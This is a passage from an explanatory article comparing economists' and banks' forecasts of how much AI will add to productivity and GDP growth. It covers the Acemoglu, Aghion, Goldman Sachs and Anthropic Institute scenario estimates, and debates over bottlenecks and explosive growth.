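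Other task-based estimates tend to fall between the two. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper that accounts for likely adoption rates, estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) use projections for 65 US industries to estimate a gain of up to 0.9 points.

The evidence so far does not show which inputs are better. The Penn Wharton estimate for 2025 is below even Acemoglu's yearly average. But if the executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues are right, AI raised labour productivity that year by a large part of the gain Acemoglu expects over ten years.

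### Aghion's 1.08 points

Philippe Aghion, who won the Nobel prize in 2025, gave a higher figure at a conference in China in September 2026. He said AI could add about 1.08 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, according to 紫牛新闻's *诺奖得主阿吉翁外滩演讲：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点，超过IT革命* (2026).

Most of this is the 0.68 points from 2024, and the rest is at least 0.4 points for AI's help in producing new ideas. The 0.4 is less secure, because Aghion and Bunel said in 2024 that the effect on ideas was difficult to quantify and its timing highly uncertain. Aghion also described the 0.68 as a lower bound, which is true only in that it leaves out new ideas, since the range he published with Bunel goes down to 0.07.

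Aghion attached conditions too. He fears that the few large companies that dominate cloud computing and AI chips will keep out new competitors. He thinks the successful firms of the computer boom did the same before US productivity growth slowed.

### Acemoglu in 2026

Acemoglu has barely changed his estimates. In a June interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, he expected total factor productivity to rise by about 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1 to 1.5% higher.

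In his July essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, Acemoglu expects AI to take over less than 5% of work in ten years. He argues that AI is not yet reliable or versatile enough to do whole jobs, and that companies have to change a great deal before they can use it well (also in the Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化*, 2026). He points to speech recognition, where the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking already recognised words with 95% accuracy in 1997. Consumers still got little out of the technology for the next twenty years, partly because of compatibility problems and a corporate takeover.

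The essay's 5% is close to the paper's 4.6%, but the paper's figure includes tasks that people still do with AI's help, while the essay's covers only work that AI does entirely. AI could therefore assist with much more work even if it fully takes over less than 5%, as the essay forecasts. IT之家's *10年内仅5%：诺奖经济学家背书，AI不会大规模抢走你的饭碗* (2026) reported that in October Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, cited the forecast on X.

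The essay also applies Solow's complaint about computers to AI, saying that the gains have not appeared in the productivity statistics. That view was common a year earlier, but by July, after Furman and Imas had changed their minds, it needed qualification.

Acemoglu still considers AI "potentially very important and transformative", as he put it in an October debate collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He objects that companies are building it to replace people. He would prefer tools that let workers do things they could not do before, such as software that warns teachers which pupils are about to struggle. In an August interview with Fortune (2026), he was pleased that Brynjolfsson increasingly argues for the same thing.

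Acemoglu also told Lichtenberg that automation could produce huge productivity gains, which would prove his forecast wrong, but that this would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly everything people can). He doubts that such AI is close, because current models still fail at work that depends on judgement and context.

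## Larger forecasts and the limits on growth

In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They estimated that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, and that it could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion.

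### How Goldman Sachs reached 1.5 points a year

The economists used a US database that breaks more than 900 occupations down into work activities. They judged that AI could do 13 of the 39 activities, up to a difficulty of 4 on a scale of 7. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a 4, while analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is a 6. They ruled out jobs that are mostly physical or outdoors. They estimated that about a quarter of all US work was exposed to AI, including 46% of work in office support and 6% in construction.

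They then assumed that AI would replace workers in occupations where it could do at least half of the work. These workers make up 7% of the workforce, and most would find new jobs in which they are only slightly less productive. Another 63% would keep their jobs and get more done. The economists estimated how much more from five studies of firms that had adopted AI. Output per worker at these firms typically grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster afterwards.

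The evidence for this last input is weak. The studies date from 2019 to 2022, so they cover older kinds of AI, and firms that adopt a technology early may have been growing faster anyway. Babina and colleagues found no gain in sales per worker.

The result also depends on how capable AI becomes. If it can only do tasks up to a difficulty of 2, such as skimming a short article for the main point, the boost falls to 0.3 points a year. If the limit is 6, the boost rises to 2.9 points. Spreading the gains over 20 years instead of 10 halves the yearly figure.

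Hatzius and colleagues estimate that AI would raise world GDP by 7%. They also put the global boost to productivity growth at 1.4 percentage points a year, which would compound to about 15% over ten years. They do not explain why GDP would rise by only about half as much.

### Why Acemoglu's figure is so much lower

The two estimates start from similar shares of exposed work, a quarter for Goldman Sachs and 20% for Acemoglu. But Acemoglu assumes that using AI will be profitable in only 23% of exposed tasks within ten years. Goldman Sachs makes no such reduction, because its ten years begin only once about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. It chose that point because the productivity booms from electric motors and personal computers began at about that level of adoption, about 20 years after each invention. Its forecast therefore has no start date, and its ten years may barely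 overlap with Acemoglu's.

The assumed savings differ too. In the median of Goldman's five studies, a worker's output grows 2.6 percentage points a year faster. Over ten years, that makes the worker about 29% more productive across the whole job, while Acemoglu's 27% saving applies only to the hours that AI affects. Goldman Sachs also forecasts a different measure, labour productivity rather than TFP.

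### The bank's baseline is much lower

In March 2023 Goldman Sachs considered the 1.5 points too uncertain to include in its regular economic forecasts. When it added AI to those forecasts that October, it assumed a much smaller effect. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman lifts US, global long-term growth forecasts on AI boost* (2023) reports that the bank expected AI to add 0.1 points to US GDP growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034, because companies would take time to adopt it. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* puts the average effect in 2034 at 0.3 points for other developed economies and 0.2 for the more advanced emerging ones.

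| Forecast | Date | Measure | Period | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues | March 2023 | US labour productivity | Ten years, once half of firms have adopted AI | 1.5 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs baseline | October 2023 | US GDP | 2034 | 0.4 points |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | US TFP | Ten years | Less than 0.07 points a year |
| OECD | 2024 | TFP | Ten years | 0.25–0.6 points a year |
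| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | TFP | Ten years | 0.68 points a year |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2025 | US TFP | 2025 only | 0.01 points |

The rows use different measures, so small differences between them mean little. Even so, Goldman's baseline is closer to the OECD's range than to the bank's own headline figure.

Other early forecasts varied just as widely. In 2023, the consulting firm McKinsey forecast that AI would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, while Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek forecast 2.8 points (Cunningham, 2025, *Forecasts of AI growth extended*).

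### Data centres add to GDP before AI does

AI also raises GDP through investment, whether or not it makes work more efficient. When a company builds a data centre, the spending counts as investment even if nobody has used the building yet. Carollo and colleagues find that this investment has climbed sharply, pushing up the price of memory chips.

Such spending adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose companies in a $30 trillion economy raise their spending on data centres from $300 billion to $450 billion in a year. If everything they buy is produced domestically, the increase adds 0.5 points to GDP growth. If they spend $450 billion again the next year, they add nothing to growth, and if they go back to $300 billion, the drop subtracts about 0.5 points. Imported chips make the effect smaller, since GDP excludes imports. Goldman Sachs said in October 2026 that the boost from data-centre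 construction was near its peak.

According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its later effects. Companies often record the cost of training a model as a running expense, so the statistics miss part of the investment in AI even though they count buildings and equipment.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a model that can produce almost any of these forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what each set of assumptions would mean for the US economy by the start of 2030, but does not say which scenario is most likely.

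All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks, and people use it for 10% of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all work.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
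| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **TFP, compared with no AI** | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| **GDP, compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **GDP growth over the previous year** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Unemployment** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year, so the modest scenario adds 0.4 points and the extreme one 13.4.

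The TFP gain comes from nearly the same formula as Acemoglu's. In the substantial scenario it is 0.6 (labour's share of income) × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The 0.45 is the 57% gain expressed as a logarithm. The MIT Stone Center calculates that this comes to 0.51 points a year, less than Aghion and Bunel's 0.68.

GDP rises much more than TFP because AI that works alone needs computers to run on. In the extreme scenario the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. If investors were slower to supply that capital, GDP would be about 21% higher instead of 32%.

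Growth of 15% also requires AI to spread very fast, from 1.4% of all work to 30% in three and a half years. In the modest scenario, its share reaches 4%.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The respondents were not forecasting GDP, and about 30% of them expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

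### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Some people at AI companies expect growth like that in the extreme scenario, or faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 15% a year. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think growth that fast is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they believe an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call 4 to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline but stress that it isn't a forecast.

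Even a baseline of 4 to 5% annual growth would be remarkable. It is at least two points above the current rate of about 2%, so these sceptics expect more from AI than Goldman Sachs did in 2023. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one that grows by 16.6% is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion. Normally each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many people to work with it. If machines can do the people's work too, that limit disappears. They argue that for this to produce double-digit growth, five things all have to be true:

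1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the economy's value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

Fast automation is the easiest condition to check, and so far most firms use AI only lightly. Cyberattacks are harder to predict. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system, and damage to one essential part of the economy can be very costly for the rest.

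A less obvious limit on growth is the need for buyers. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that large-scale automation would make investment a bigger share of the economy and consumption a smaller one. Companies might then earn too little from consumers to keep paying for new AI.

In Korinek's model, capital is worth 3.5 times annual output, and 5% of it wears out every year. To keep capital growing in line with output, the economy has to invest 3.5 × (growth rate + 5%) of what it produces. That is 24.5% of output at 2% growth and 52.5% at 10% growth. More productive machines would lower the ratio of capital to output and leave more for consumers.

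The five conditions may be stricter than a short burst of growth requires. In Korinek's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% even though research has improved technology by only 0.6% by 2030. Sustaining that pace for decades would be harder, because firms eventually run out of tasks to automate.

### What happens when a fifth of all tasks become free

Many economists see the main limit in the condition about spending. Even if architects' drawings cost nothing, a builder would still have to pay for bricks and bricklayers, which make up most of the cost, so tasks like bricklaying are bottlenecks.

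How much these limits restrict growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. At that value, if a task becomes 10% cheaper than the others, people use only about 5% more of it, so its share of total spending falls.

Suppose AI makes tasks worth 20% of all costs completely free. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output is

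*Y* = 1 ÷ (0.2² ÷ *a* + 0.8² ÷ *b*)

where *a* is the amount of work done in the tasks that AI will take over and *b* the amount in all the others. At the start *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, which makes output 1. Once the first group is free, *a* can be as large as anyone likes, and 0.2² ÷ *a* shrinks to zero.

If the workers and machines in the other tasks stay as they are, *b* is still 0.8 and output rises to 1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 0.8) = 1.25. If everyone who used to do the automated tasks moves to the other tasks, *b* rises to 1 and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56. Output therefore grows by 25% in the first case and about 56% in the second, no matter how good AI gets at the automated tasks.

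The same calculation for larger shares gives much larger gains. The yearly rates assume that the change takes ten years.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if other inputs stay fixed | Output if freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times (2.3% a year) | 1.56 times (4.6% a year) |
| 50% | 2 times (7.2% a year) | 4 times (14.9% a year) |
| 80% | 5 times (17.5% a year) | 25 times (38% a year) |

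Adding the 2.3% to ordinary growth of 2% gives about 4.3% a year, which is within Moll and Imas's range. People who lose their jobs do not all move to new ones at once, so the true figure for a 20% share would probably be between the figures in the two columns.

Computers are the best historical evidence for bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones's point that a desktop machine is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, so even unlimited free software would add only around 2% to output if nothing else changed.

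In another of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The table, which assumes an elasticity of 0.5, gives a rise of 100% for the same share with other inputs fixed. An elasticity of 0.2 would produce Jones's figure.

Much therefore depends on a number that economists do not know well. Korinek and colleagues trace their 0.5 to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, but note that other estimates are above 1. At 1 or more, cheap tasks can replace expensive ones so easily that free tasks would raise output without limit, and there would be no bottlenecks in this sense.

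### The case for explosive growth

The table also shows why bottlenecks do not discourage optimists. A bottleneck matters less once AI can also do that task, and the gains grow quickly as fewer tasks remain unautomated. Jones agrees that growth would accelerate if AI automated the vast majority of tasks. The disagreement is largely about how soon that could happen.

The speed of automation matters even if AI automates much less. If 30% of tasks come to cost nothing and the inputs they used move to other tasks, output doubles. That is growth of about 5% a year if it takes 15 years, and 15% a year if it takes five. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The researchers who built the model were surprised that growth took off so early.

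Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give another reason to expect very fast growth. Companies can copy an AI worker as soon as they have the computers to run it, whereas a human worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate. A larger economy could then pay for more AI workers, some of which would do research. Everyone can use a new idea at the same time, so doubling the workers, the machines and the stock of ideas more than doubles output, and growth speeds up. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and conclude that none of them decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's.

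Research matters because making tasks cheaper raises productivity only once. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare this one-time gain to that from the light bulb, which stopped adding to productivity growth once everyone had one. A microscope is different because scientists keep using it to make new discoveries.

Korinek and colleagues find little effect from research by 2030. Much research still involves physical work, such as running experiments, and new ideas get harder to find. In the extreme scenario, the economy spends enough extra on research to improve technology by about 10% in the long run, but most of that improvement arrives decades later. Their model leaves out some of the ways better AI could speed up the automation of research, so they regard the result as a lower bound. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which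 would remove some physical bottlenecks.

Economists have tried to settle the question with history. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. The gains from automating a task therefore continue long after a machine takes it over, but they come slowly. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that this will persuade optimists, because the model includes nothing specific to AI. Someone who thinks AI will soon be able to do nearly all work has little reason to expect it to spread as earlier machines did.

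Both sides allow for growth far faster than normal. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because of earlier automation. Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.
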